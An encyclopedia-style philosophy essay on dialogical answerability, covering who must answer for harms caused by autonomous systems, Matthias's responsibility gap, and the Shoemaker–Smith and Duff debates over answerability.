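# Dialogical answerability: who must answer for what autonomous systems do

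## The problem: harm by a machine with no one clearly responsible

Dialogical answerability is a view in moral philosophy about who is responsible when an autonomous system, such as a driverless car or a program that diagnoses disease, harms someone. It holds that responsibility is largely a duty to answer the people affected. The answer can be an explanation, an apology, a remedy or a reform, and those people can question it and reject it. The label is not specific to one author. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019), Mark Coeckelbergh called responsibility "relational and communicative, perhaps even dialogical". In *Find the Gap* (2024), Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant described a "dialogical process" through which people who hold one another responsible become better at acting responsibly.

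Both works address an older puzzle. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn will sometimes cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. The philosopher John Danaher called it an obscure article in an obscure journal (The Irish Times, 2023), but it started a debate that continues today.

### Autonomous systems and the people in them

An autonomous system consists of software, machines and people that together can act with little or no human supervision. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, 2022) gives a definition of this kind, and Vallor and Vierkant use nearly the same words. The people are easy to overlook, as UKRI, the UK's public research funder, did in *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched*. It describes autonomous systems as technologies, from software algorithms to robots, that make decisions with varying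 levels of human control. This description is closer to ordinary usage, but it leaves people outside the system.

Vallor and Vierkant treat autonomous systems as sociotechnical systems, which include the people who build, run, use and regulate the machine as well as the machine itself. A driverless taxi has no driver, but engineers maintain its software and a company decides which streets it serves. That company is the deployer, the organisation that puts a system to work on or among other people. Since automation takes a person out of one task but leaves many other people involved, the difficulty must be that none of them seems to stand in the right relation to the harm.

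### Control and knowledge

Philosophers have usually held that a person is morally responsible for an act, and so open to praise or blame, only if she meets two conditions. The control condition requires that she control the act, and the knowledge condition requires that she know what she is doing. Coeckelbergh traces both to Aristotle, who held that an action must have its origin in the agent and that the agent must not be ignorant of what he is doing.

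*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the knowledge and control conditions for moral responsibility with an example from a gym. John presses a button that starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he did not know what he was doing, and it seems wrong to blame him. If somebody shoved him against the button, he lacked control, and blame again seems wrong. John caused the fall in both cases, so causing a harm is not the same as being morally responsible for it.

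But ignorance does not always excuse someone. Suppose a sign above the button warned that pressing it starts the treadmill, and John never bothered to read the sign. Most philosophers would then say that John is to blame for not knowing, and therefore for the broken arm. Anyone who puts an unpredictable machine to work could be blamed in a similar way, and those who hold designers or deployers responsible rely on this argument.

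### Matthias's argument

Matthias applied the two conditions to machines that learn. His argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Learning machines act in ways that their makers and operators cannot predict or control in the particular case.
2. People are not blameworthy for what they could neither foresee nor prevent.
3. The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot bear the blame either.
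4. So for some harms no one is responsible, although justice seems to demand that someone be.

A harm of this sort is a responsibility gap because it seems to call for holding someone responsible, yet no one meets the usual conditions. Matthias says little about the third premise because he takes the gap to concern the human side of the relationship. Vallor and Vierkant supply it, arguing that a responsible agent needs at least moral awareness, understanding and judgment, and that no existing machine has them.

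Most of the 2004 paper defends the first premise. Matthias observes that the maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual. The manual lists what the device will do in normal use, so an operator who follows it can decide what happens. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone burns down his house with a candle that works as candles do, he is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody who knows how to use a candle expects it to explode. A learning machine has no fixed list of behaviours to hand over, because it keeps changing after it leaves the factory.

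Matthias then follows the programmer's loss of control from one technique to the next. Someone who writes a conventional program can inspect every statement, and any error is hers. An expert system stores its knowledge as explicit rules, which she can still look up and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so she can only check its output on test cases. A reinforcement learning system improves by trial and error while it is already in use, so her tests go out of date. It also cannot learn without making errors, so they are no longer faults that a careful engineer could have removed. In genetic programming, a simulated evolution writes the program, and she does not even define its parts. Good average performance does not settle who is responsible in a particular case. To borrow Matthias's illustration,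 even if 97 per cent of lifts ran within 1 per cent of their best performance, someone would still have to determine who is responsible for what one lift did.

Matthias thinks it unrealistic to avoid the gap by doing without such machines, because simple, checkable programs cannot explore planets, control traffic or diagnose illness. He adds, without offering evidence, that most citizens would not accept leaving these tasks undone. He also rejects the idea that a human expert could check every output. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for rural areas that have no senior pathologist. The program would be unnecessary if an expert were there to check its results.

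Some of Matthias's examples support his argument better than others. The first is a Mars rover that learns from video images which terrain is hard to cross, and then drives into a hole. Perhaps nobody is responsible, but the accident injures no one, and Matthias himself says that society simply bears the cost when a remotely controlled rover is lost in a sandstorm. The cancer program fits the first premise badly. Its designers deliberately designed it to err towards false alarms rather than missed cancers, so they could foresee that some healthy people would receive a frightening diagnosis, though not which ones. In a third case, an adaptive lift strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning, though not for what this lift did.

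The most persuasive case involves AIBO, a toy robot dog sold by Sony that could learn new movements. Matthias imagines an advanced version that learns to gallop because this saves battery power, then runs into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents did not expect it. Unlike in the Mars case, a person is hurt, and there is a strong sense that somebody ought to answer for it.

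A gap requires both that sense and the absence of anyone who is responsible. *Responsibility Gaps*, Michael Da Silva's (2024) survey of the literature, gives the example of a storm that destroys a house after everyone has taken all reasonable precautions. The owner may long for someone to hold responsible, but there is no gap, because few people think on reflection that anyone should be. Anyone who denies that autonomous systems create gaps can therefore argue either that someone is responsible for the robot dog's collision after all or that the collision was bad luck, like the storm.

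### Many hands and many things

Matthias's gap could arise even if one engineer had built the machine alone. In practice, many people each contribute a little to a machine, so it is also hard to find an individual who is responsible for the harm it does. Dennis Thompson (1980) described this difficulty, known as the problem of many hands, in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them.

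Coeckelbergh illustrates the problem with a crash in Arizona in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Those who might be responsible include the software's developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the person in the car, the pedestrian and the state that regulated the tests. The software seems to have registered the pedestrian as a false positive, which points towards the developers, but there were many of them. People who worked on software earlier may also share responsibility. Developers may inherit code from people they cannot trace, and software written to recognise faces for medical purposes may later be used in police surveillance. Some of those involved also have reasons to misdescribe their part.

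Coeckelbergh adds "many things" to the many hands. An aircraft or a car combines sensors, software and connections, and the fault may be in a component that has nothing to do with AI, or in the way two components interact. He cites the suggestion that a malfunctioning sensor played a part in the crash of Lion Air flight 610. An investigator therefore has to work out what failed before asking who made, installed or maintained it, and each additional component adds manufacturers and mechanics who might be responsible.

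*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter which denies that AI must create a responsibility gap, uses a ferry disaster to distinguish Matthias's problem from that of dividing responsibility among several people. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had fitted no warning lights. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out how much each was responsible for. In a true gap, even the best inquiry would find nobody responsible.

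Yet Da Silva lists the same ferry among possible gaps, following the philosopher Philip Pettit. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify individuals whose fault was serious enough to justify a fitting penalty. For Da Silva, a gap is a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that theories can assign and the amount that is strongly intuitive, and small shares may not add up to enough. His survey also includes an example with only three people and no machine. A committee will cut pay to fund safety measures only if a majority says yes to each of three questions. Each member says no to at least one question, and so opposes the cut, but every question gets a majority and the cut goes through.

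The stricter usage is more helpful when considering remedies, because better records and a more patient inquiry can reduce a problem of many hands but would not narrow the gap that Matthias describes. The two may look much the same to the bereaved, since nobody comes forward in either case.

### Resentment, liability and trust

Much of the modern discussion of responsibility goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment", which helps explain why it matters that nobody comes forward, even if someone pays. Strawson began with the feelings through which people hold one another responsible, which he called reactive attitudes. The person on the receiving end feels resentment or gratitude, onlookers feel indignation, and the one who acted feels guilt. *Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that these attitudes respond to the regard or disregard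 people show each other, which is why an accidental injury provokes less resentment than the same injury inflicted with contempt. Resentment can lapse because a person has an excuse or because she is exempt. If she has an excuse, such as that the harm was an accident nobody could have foreseen, others can still demand respect from her. If she is exempt, like a very young child, others take what Strawson called the objective attitude and think about how to manage or train her. In these terms, the parents of the child whom the robot dog knocked down face a machine that is exempt and people who all have excuses.

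Compensation may not settle the matter. Legal liability is a duty to pay or otherwise make good, and a court can sometimes impose it without finding that anyone behaved badly. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone is a proper target of blame or other moral demands. Matthias mostly does not separate the two, but he notes that where the law finds nobody liable for the stranded executive's losses, one can still ask who is morally responsible. Vallor and Vierkant consider a case of legal penalty without moral blame. They imagine a driverless car that ploughs through a homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam, and argue that a corporate fine alone would neither satisfy the victims nor restore public trust. Their argument rests on intuition, though a plausible one. Matthias later took up the legal question in *From coder to creator* (2009), which proposed five criteria for a purely legal responsibility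 of machines. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

Trust is likewise distinct from trustworthiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust is an attitude towards someone, while trustworthiness is the property of deserving trust. People sometimes trust swindlers and distrust honest strangers. The UK's £33 million Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, which funded some of the research on answerability, aimed for systems that were "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice", according to the University of Southampton's *Centre for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. Passengers could stop trusting a safe driverless bus once they learn that nobody will answer for an accident. A deployer could also win their trust with reassuring advertisements even though nobody is prepared to answer for one.

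On his first page, Matthias gives two accounts of what it means to judge a person responsible. On the first, she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked. On the second, she is a proper target of reactive attitudes such as resentment. Both accounts involve someone else, who asks or resents. But Matthias makes control a condition of both, and he spends the rest of the paper looking for a person with enough control without finding one. Coeckelbergh returns to the other party by asking to whom an agent is responsible, as well as for what, and he calls the person affected by the act the patient of responsibility.

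Ann-Katrien Oimann and Fabio Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024), trace much of the disagreement about gaps to an older one that Strawson began. Some philosophers think facts about an agent's control and knowledge come first and determine whom others may hold responsible. Others think the practice of holding people responsible comes first. Oimann and Tollon found no author who took the second view and still believed in a gap, although Vallor and Vierkant come close, since they start from the practice and find a different kind of gap. The same division affects where an inquiry into the robot dog would begin. It could first look for someone who caused the child's injury with enough knowledge and control to deserve blame, and end if there is no such person. Or it could begin by asking who owes the child and his parents an answer.

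## What it means to be answerable

A neighbour who saw the robot dog knock the child over could tell his parents exactly what happened, but it would make no sense for them to ask her to answer for it. Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, explains answerability with a similar contrast between an eyewitness, who gives a detached report of events, and an answerable person, who explains what moved her to act and what good she saw in doing so. Sometimes the answerable person also has a duty to explain this when asked, particularly to people she has harmed.

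Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, defines a person as answerable for something if it makes sense, in principle, to demand that she justify it. Nobody is answerable for her height or her heartbeat. "Why are you so short?" can be a request for a cause, but not for a justification. The definition extends beyond actions to most beliefs, desires and emotions, and to many things people fail to notice or forget to do, because these usually reflect what people take to matter. The words "in principle" allow for cases in which nobody is in a position to make the demand, and for a person who has forgotten her reasons or never consciously thought about them.

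Both definitions describe narrow answerability, which means being open to a demand for one's reasons. Wide answerability means being open to a demand for any fitting answer, including an excuse, an apology, a remedy or a reform. Vallor and Vierkant use the wide notion, which they take from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. The narrow notion is easier to define, and philosophers have mostly argued about how it relates to the rest of moral responsibility.

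### Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility

Smith was replying to a paper by David Shoemaker with the same main title. Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) argued that a complete theory needs three distinct conceptions of responsibility. He was criticizing the philosopher T. M. Scanlon and others, including Smith, who had developed Scanlon's ideas.

Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, describes a driver who speeds home to watch a football match and runs someone over. The example helps separate attributability, answerability and accountability. The act is attributable to the driver because it expresses his character, in this case his lack of concern for other people's safety. He is answerable for it because he can explain his judgment that seeing the start of the match mattered more than driving slowly. His accountability depends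 on the regard he showed the person he hit, and it affects whether others may resent or punish him. Giubilini uses the driver only to illustrate attributability. The other two applications follow Shoemaker's 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, which ties attributability to character, answerability to judgment and accountability to regard.

The book also contains a test for answerability. An answerable agent "could in principle cite his or her 'instead of' reasons" (quoted in Tigard, 2021, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*). The agent must be able to say why she did this instead of that. The driver passes even though his reason is terrible, because the test requires only that he have one to cite. A baby who knocks a cup off a table fails, because she was not choosing between knocking it over and leaving it alone.

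Shoemaker's main evidence for the division is that a person can have one of the three kinds of responsibility without another. A serial killer's mother may still love him although she judges him worthless. Her love is a deep part of who she is, so it is attributable to her. But Shoemaker thinks it would be pointless to ask her to justify it, since it does not depend on reasons. He therefore counts it as attributability without answerability.

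Shoemaker separates answerability from accountability with the example of a married couple, George and Martha. Every year Martha hints at the anniversary present she would like, but George misses the hints and buys carnations, her least favourite flowers. Eventually she gives up. She is disappointed in him, but she doesn't resent him or want to sanction him. In a second version, Martha discovers that George has been having several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker says that George is answerable for the carnations but accountable for the affairs, because the affairs violate demands that define the relationship.

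The division matters most for people whose capacities are incomplete. Shoemaker applies it to the psychopath, and the 2015 book extends it to other people on the margins of responsibility. We can then say that such a person is open to some moral responses but not to others, instead of having to call them either responsible or not.

### Smith's argument for a single kind

Smith replies that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She doubts that the mother's love for the killer is independent of reasons. A woman who gave him up for adoption at birth and never saw him again would presumably not feel it. The love therefore seems to respond to a shared history, which the mother could cite if asked. Smith admits, though, that neither side can prove its reading of such cases.

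Smith's better argument starts from obsessive-compulsive disorder, which explains much of what some people feel and do and affects how others deal with them. If people were responsible for every trait that explained their motives in this way, they would be responsible for having the disorder, and hardly anyone believes that. Smith imagines someone who calls Joe a coward for not visiting an injured friend in hospital, then takes the word back on learning that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. She infers that even a judgment about character presupposes that the person is answerable for the attitudes behind it.

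Smith explains accountability by changing one detail of the carnation story. Martha loses patience and tells George resentfully that she does not like carnations. George has done the same thing as before, so it would be odd if her outburst had made him responsible in a new sense. For Smith, accountability is answerability in cases where someone has violated an obligation to others. Disappointment, resentment and censure lie on one continuum, and the appropriate response depends on how serious the failure was and on the relationship between the people involved.

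This is a good objection to Shoemaker's 2011 paper, which defines accountability partly by whether others may impose sanctions. It is probably weaker against the 2015 version, in which accountability depends on the regard George showed, however Martha reacts. The argument from illness also raises a problem for Smith, as she acknowledges. Someone who cannot leave the house for fear of contamination seems to judge, mistakenly, that going out is dangerous. If so, she is answerable for her fear on Smith's definition. Smith replies that the disorder breaks the usual connection between a person's attitude and her judgment, but she does not show how.

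The dispute is about more than labels. Fernando Rudy-Hiller argues in *It's (almost) all about desert* that theorists of responsibility disagree most basically about deserved harm. Someone who thinks that responsible people must sometimes deserve to suffer, for instance through blame, is likely to find answerability too mild to be all there is to responsibility. For autonomous systems, the choice between Shoemaker's and Smith's accounts affects what a responsibility gap would be. On Shoemaker's division, an engineer might be answerable for a decision although nobody could fairly punish her for it, so the gap might affect accountability alone. On Smith's account, anyone who is answerable is open to the full range of moral responses if she has violated a moral norm, and if nobody is answerable, nobody is morally responsible in any sense.

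But Smith and Shoemaker agree that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment. The robot dog's gallop reflected nobody's judgment. The manufacturer could give reasons for selling a toy that keeps learning in people's homes, but it had none for the gallop. Narrow answerability therefore applies to decisions made before the accident, but not to the behaviour that hurt the child.

In *Moral Responsibility and the Moral Community*, Michael Zimmerman (2016) denies that moral responsibility consists in answerability, as part of a broader argument that it is not essentially interpersonal. A murderer who is the last person alive seems responsible for the killing even though he has nobody to answer to. Smith can reply that a demand for justification would still make sense if there were anyone to make it. That reply protects her definition but makes the other party hypothetical, so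 it is not enough for a view on which responsibility is largely a duty owed to particular people.

### Duff on answering and liability

Duff starts with the practice of calling people to account. In *Answering for Crime* (2007), he distinguishes responsibility, which he understands as answerability, from liability. The criminal trial illustrates the difference. *The Reciprocity of Criminal Responsibility* (Duff 2024) describes a court as calling a defendant to answer to a charge. If the prosecution proves the charge, the defendant must also answer for the wrong. He is liable to conviction and punishment only if he has no answer that clears him.

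Suppose a woman admits that she broke a man's arm but pleads self-defence. She has to answer for the injury, but a good answer defeats her liability. Duff's *Responsibility and Reciprocity* (2018) explains that she must offer enough evidence to create a reasonable doubt about her guilt, and the prosecution must then disprove the defence. A person can thus owe an answer before anyone has established that she deserves blame. Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) uses the same distinction to separate strict liability from strict answerability, an idea that later became important for harms that are nobody's fault.

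Duff thinks that the law's distinction between offences and defences matches the distinction between answerability and liability. Luis Duarte D'Almeida argues in *O Call Me Not to Justify the Wrong* that it does not. The moral distinction between answerability and liability could survive this objection, since someone accused of breaking a promise can also clear herself with a good answer. But in *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, Duff argues against Shoemaker that answerability works analogously in moral and legal settings, and a poor fit with the law would weaken that claim.

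Duff holds that a person is responsible for something, to someone, under the norms of a particular practice. That someone must have the standing to call her to account. Duff says that if he misses a drink with a friend for no good reason, he answers to the friend and perhaps to their circle. He could tell a stranger who demanded an explanation that it was none of her business. Duff adds that those who demand an answer must be ready to listen to it, and to answer in turn. Scanlon disagrees about standing, because he bases blame on a concern that all rational beings ideally have for one another. Duff's view seems closer to how people treat minor wrongs. It less obviously fits serious ones, because strangers often think they are entitled to ask about a death on a public road.

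### What can count as an answer

Vallor and Vierkant credit Duff with recognising how varied answers can be. A harmed person may have no interest in an explanation and may want something else instead. An everyday case shows the range. A woman promises to drive a friend to a hospital appointment but does not turn up, and the friend misses it. She might answer with:

- a reason, for example that she wanted to finish watching a film
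- a justification, for example that she had stopped to help at a road accident
- an excuse, for example that her car broke down and her phone was dead
- an apology for letting her friend down
- restitution, such as paying the fee for the missed appointment
- a promise to drive her friend to the next one
- a reform, such as having the car serviced regularly.

Narrow answerability concerns the reason and the justification. The reason explains a person's choice without showing that it was right, whereas the justification is meant to show that it was. An excuse concedes that something went wrong but denies that she was at fault. Restitution and reform are actions rather than statements. These answers are not interchangeable. If she missed an appointment with a friend because she was helping at an accident, she may have little to apologise for, but the friend still needs another appointment.

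In *Varieties of answerability* (2023), Kiener looks for what these answers have in common. He describes answerability as the idea that it can be apt, fitting or even obligatory for a person to explain, justify or excuse her conduct to others. The reason must be an intrinsic connection between the conduct and her moral agency, not the good consequences of answering. A gifted public speaker who had nothing to do with an accident is therefore not answerable for it, even if his apology would comfort the victims more than anyone else's.

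Kiener discusses three ways of explaining the connection. Some philosophers, such as Smith, say that the conduct reflects the agent's evaluative judgments. Others, such as Duff, treat answerability as a social or legal practice. A third account treats it as a disposition for an inner dialogue, in which a person puts the questions to herself. Kiener argues that an adequate view of responsibility has to draw on all three. This seems sensible, because each has a weakness. If judgment is all that matters, it is hard to explain why anyone in particular may demand an answer. An unfair practice can require answers from people who had no real connection with the harm. An inner dialogue may satisfy the agent without giving the person she harmed an answer.

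Kiener's definition is in some tension with how Vallor and Vierkant use answerability. They justify wide answerability largely by its effects, since giving answers helps people become more responsible. The two positions are compatible if good effects justify the practice and a person's connection with the harm determines who has to answer. Without that second condition, the gifted speaker would again be a candidate for having to answer.

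### The unthinking blow

In one of two examples that Vallor and Vierkant use to test the narrow notion, a person strikes another without thinking. He has no reason to give, and the blow may seem to him to have come from outside himself. Yet he recognises that the person he hit has a right to demand his reasons. Vallor and Vierkant follow Kiener in concluding that people can be answerable even when they cannot give the kind of answer others demand.

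On a strict reading of Shoemaker's test, the attacker is not answerable, because he cannot say why he lashed out instead of keeping his hands still. This conclusion is hard to believe. The example is less damaging to Smith, who does not require people to be aware of their reasons. She could say that the blow expressed irritation or contempt, and that the attacker can be asked to defend those attitudes even if he had not noticed them. Shoemaker might also say that the attacker could "in principle" discover his reasons on reflection. Vallor and Vierkant reply that the reasons people discover this way are often confabulated, so the attacker might sincerely but wrongly say that he had been startled.

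A clearer test would be a blow that reflects no judgment at all, such as when a man flings out an arm in his sleep and bruises his wife's face. If she asks why he did it, she can only be asking for a cause, as with the question about height. Most people would still expect him to apologize, and to see a doctor or sleep in another room if it kept happening. On the wide notion, those could be answers he owes her. Someone who accepts only the narrow notion could agree that he should do these things, but would have to explain the duty another way.

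*Answerability without reasons* suggests a position between these two. It argues that people are answerable for their intentional actions because practical standards apply to them, not because they act for reasons. People have the capacity to carry out complex actions, which opens them to criticism when they fall short. On this view, somebody who deliberately hits another person for no reason is still answerable. The sleeping husband probably is not, since he was not exercising that capacity. Whether the unthinking attacker is answerable would depend on whether he meant to hit anyone, which the example leaves unclear.

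### The borrowed car

In the other example, someone borrows a friend's car, parks it safely and sees a passing car sideswipe it. The friend finds the damage and reasonably assumes the borrower caused it. Vallor and Vierkant say the borrower must at least explain what happened. Once she does, the friend no longer has grounds for indignation. But the borrower is still "on the hook" in other ways. For example, she should help her friend file a detailed police report.

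The damage does not reflect the borrower's judgment, so on the narrow notion she is not answerable for it. She is answerable for where she parked, but that was a sensible choice. Duff's distinction describes her position better. She has to answer to an accusation, and her answer shows that she has no wrong to answer for. This accounts for the explanation she owes and does not stretch the meaning of "answer" very far.

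It does not explain why the borrower helps with the police report, since by then she has already cleared herself. Vallor and Vierkant point to the trust between the friends. By helping, the borrower shows that she cares about what her friend entrusted to her, and she becomes a more responsible borrower. The duty to help may come simply from friendship, but she would also be expected to report the damage and help with the paperwork if she had rented the car from a stranger. This suggests that the duty comes from having had charge of the car, although a rental contract would usually require the same thing.

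### Where answerability runs out

A person who causes harm does not always have to answer for it. Giubilini discusses an example of Kiener's in which a person opens a door and breaks a vase that she had no reason to expect behind it. According to Kiener, she owes neither an explanation nor an apology, because she had no obligation to guard against breaking vases. He contrasts her with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Drivers do have an obligation to guard against hitting people, so Kiener thinks the driver must answer for the accident.

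Many people would apologise for the vase anyway, but that may be politeness. The verdict also depends on the setting. A porter who broke the vase while moving furniture through an antiques shop would have to answer for it, because taking care of fragile things is part of the job. The borrower owes her friend an explanation, even though she did not touch the other car, because she was already responsible for taking care of what was damaged. The person at the door had no such responsibility, and so owes nothing despite having broken the vase.

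This helps with the most serious objection to wide answerability, that it makes the word cover any duty to help. A pedestrian who saw the car being hit may also have a duty to describe it to the police, but no one would call him answerable for the damage. If every such duty counted, someone would trivially be answerable for whatever a machine does, since someone could nearly always help. The responsibility gap would disappear by definition, and the people harmed would be no better off.

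Vallor and Vierkant partly anticipate this when they say that a person can be called to answer for a harm only if it implicates their capacity for responsible agency "in some appropriate way". That phrase is too vague to exclude the pedestrian. The examples suggest a stricter version, on which a response counts as an answer only if the person giving it was already responsible for taking care in the matter and the response addresses a complaint from someone with the standing to make it. The borrower meets both conditions, but the pedestrian does not meet the first. A passing doctor who treats the child knocked down by the robot dog is doing her duty, but she is not answering for the collision. The manufacturer is answering for it if it pays for the treatment because the parents hold it to its duty to sell safe toys.

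One could still reserve the word "answerability" for giving reasons and treat remedies as a separate duty. Kiener comes close to this. He defines answerability in terms of giving reasons, though he accepts that answering may sometimes require only an acknowledgement or an apology. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls answerability "rationalistic". The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides can say that an injured child is owed treatment.

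If answering means only giving reasons, a manufacturer that truthfully explained why it decided to sell the robot dog would have answered in full, even if it paid nothing and kept selling the toy. On the wide notion, the parents could reply that the manufacturer had not finished answering. They could also ask it to limit the dog's speed, even if nobody could explain why the dog had learned to gallop.

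## What makes answerability a dialogue

The manufacturer of the robot dog could explain why it sold the toy, pay for the child's treatment and limit the dog's speed, all without hearing from the child's parents. The parents would then have no chance to object that the payment was too small, or to mention that the dog had bumped into the child twice before. On the dialogical view, the manufacturer owes them that chance as well.

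### The argument from the person affected

Explainability is how well people can understand why a program produced a particular output. The usual argument for it concerns the people who use the program. Coeckelbergh gives the example of a judge who relies on a program's recommendation to keep someone in prison longer but cannot explain why the program recommends it. She does not fully know what she is doing, so she does not meet the knowledge condition.

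Coeckelbergh accepts this argument and adds another, which begins with the prisoner:

1. People are responsible to someone as well as for something.
2. Those whom a decision affects may rightfully ask the person who made it for her reasons.
3. She must therefore be able to give them reasons.
4. If she relied on a program, she can do this only if the program is transparent enough to support her answer.
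5. So the people who build and use such programs owe explainability to those affected, in addition to needing it themselves.

The two arguments lead to different conclusions if the judge understands the program perfectly but the prisoner hears only the length of the sentence. The judge knows what she is doing, but she has still failed the prisoner by not explaining the sentence.

For the fourth step, engineers need only make a program transparent enough for a person to answer with its help. Coeckelbergh points out that people who explain their decisions to one another rarely give a complete chain of causes. They select what they think the listener needs, so Coeckelbergh recommends asking the people a program may affect what kind of explanation they need. This makes the task harder in another way, because somebody has to be willing and able to work out what the prisoner wants to know. In high-frequency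 trading and some military uses, decisions come too fast for anyone to give reasons in time, and Coeckelbergh thinks society should consider whether to allow so much automation there.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Coeckelbergh supports only briefly, by appealing to respect for people as autonomous and social beings. The step also seems too broad. Someone who loses a house to a higher bidder is affected by the bank's decision to lend to that bidder, but she can hardly demand the bank's reasons. Even where the step holds, it gives people a right to reasons, which a well-written letter could satisfy without the further exchange that a dialogue requires.

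### McKenna's conversation

In *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012), Michael McKenna develops Strawson's account of the reactive attitudes by comparing holding someone responsible to a stage in a conversation. He thinks a responsible person's actions have meaning, as a speaker's words do, because they show how much regard she has for others. His later paper *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value* (2019) sets out three stages, which he calls Moral Contribution, Moral Address and Moral Account.

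McKenna illustrates them with two friends, Daphne and Leslie. Leslie makes a racist remark about Hispanic people, which is her contribution. Daphne responds by not inviting her to lunch with a Hispanic friend of theirs. This addresses Leslie without words, and she can understand it because Daphne normally invites her. Leslie can then give an account of herself, such as an apology, an excuse or a defiant dismissal. She might explain that she was mimicking a colleague to mock his prejudice. If that is true, Daphne misread the remark and has no reason to go on blaming her. A reply can thus change how the other person understands the earlier exchange.

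Both parties need the same skills. Zac Cogley's review, *Michael McKenna, Conversation and Responsibility* (2013), illustrates this with Lennie, the strong, mentally limited farmhand in *Of Mice and Men*. Lennie strokes a woman's hair and cannot understand why she is frightened, so he does not grasp what he is doing to her. McKenna concludes that nobody can be fully responsible without being able to hold others responsible.

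McKenna's model lacks its first stage when applied to an autonomous system. The robot dog's gallop showed neither regard nor contempt for the child, so it was not a contribution in McKenna's sense. The parents can still write to the manufacturer, and what it does next will have a meaning. If it ignores three letters about an injured child, it shows a disregard for him that the collision did not. A conversation about responsibility can therefore begin with a question from the person harmed. This departs from McKenna, whose second stage is blame, but keeps his idea that each turn responds to the one before and can revise it.

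Cogley doubts that the comparison with conversation can explain when resentment is appropriate. "What time is it?" makes sense in almost any conversation, whereas resentment is appropriate only if someone has done wrong. McKenna concedes that making sense is not enough to justify blame, because blame hurts people. It can deprive them of company and peace of mind, and having to account for themselves interferes with their lives. In another review of the book, *Michael McKenna, Conversation and Responsibility* (2017), Paul Russell adds that someone may be entirely right to blame a person and yet express it in a way that does nothing for constructive dialogue. McKenna's model helps describe how an exchange proceeds, but a separate account is needed of who may start one.

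### Who may ask

In *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* (2005), which influenced Coeckelbergh, Duff argues that standing to call someone to account depends on the practice that the two people share. Duff gives the example of a university teacher, who answers to her students for her teaching, but not for her religious opinions unless they affect her work. People answer for crimes to their fellow citizens, through courts that claim to act in the citizens' name. This partly explains why strangers feel entitled to ask about a death on a public road. They have a claim as citizens, although they would normally pursue it through a public body rather than approach the driver directly.

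The legal philosopher John Gardner (2011, *Relations of Responsibility*) thinks Duff conflates two ideas. Gardner agrees that in one important sense a person is responsible only if there is someone to whom she is responsible, but he doubts that this must rest on some other relationship between them, such as friendship or citizenship. He also holds that a more basic kind of responsibility, the ability to explain oneself, involves no particular other person. A person may have a duty to someone to use this ability, but she cannot owe the ability itself to anyone.

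This disagreement matters for autonomous systems because the people they harm often have no earlier connection with the deployer. Suppose a driverless taxi hits a tourist on her first day in the country. Duff could say that she has a claim as a guest, since he thinks the law should protect visitors as well as citizens. A better ground for letting her question the company is that it already had a duty to take care not to hit her, whoever she was. It seems simpler to say that she may question it because its taxi hit her, but being affected cannot be sufficient, or the disappointed house buyer could question the bank too. The bank has a duty to treat its applicants fairly, but no such duty to people who bid against them.

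Gardner also warns that people use demands for an explanation to bully others, wear down their confidence or trick them into incriminating themselves. The danger is probably greater when a bank questions a customer than when the customer questions the bank, but an employee who has to face an angry customer may need protection too.

Standing to ask differs from standing to blame. Patrick Todd's *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* begins with four conditions that philosophers have proposed for standing to blame. The person who blames must not be a hypocrite, must not be involved in the wrong herself, must have good grounds for thinking the other person blameworthy, and must have some business in the matter. Todd argues that these are conditions on different things. In his example, Ian keeps interrupting his partner. Ian could tell either of two friends who blamed him for it to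 mind their own business. But one of them, Keegan, interrupts his own partner in the same way, so Ian could also ask who Keegan is to blame him. Todd thinks that Keegan should not even feel indignant, whereas the other friend may feel indignant but ought not to express it.

A person has to meet fewer conditions to ask for an answer than to blame someone. Suppose a loan officer routinely turns customers away without giving a reason, and her own bank then does the same to her. She would be a hypocrite to resent it, but the bank would still owe her its reasons. She also does not need good grounds for thinking that the bank did wrong, since she may be asking to find out.

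### What the person who asks owes in return

Those who demand an answer must listen and be ready to answer in turn. Duff adds in *Responsibility and Reciprocity* that they must also treat the other person with respect. He takes listening to mean being ready to be persuaded, which requires at least some idea of what a good answer would be. Someone who has already decided to reject every answer is making an accusation, even if they phrase it as a question.

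The duty to answer in turn applies to political communities. In *The Reciprocity of Criminal Responsibility*, Duff argues that when offenders have suffered serious social injustice, their political community keeps its standing to call them to account only if it is ready to answer to them for that injustice.

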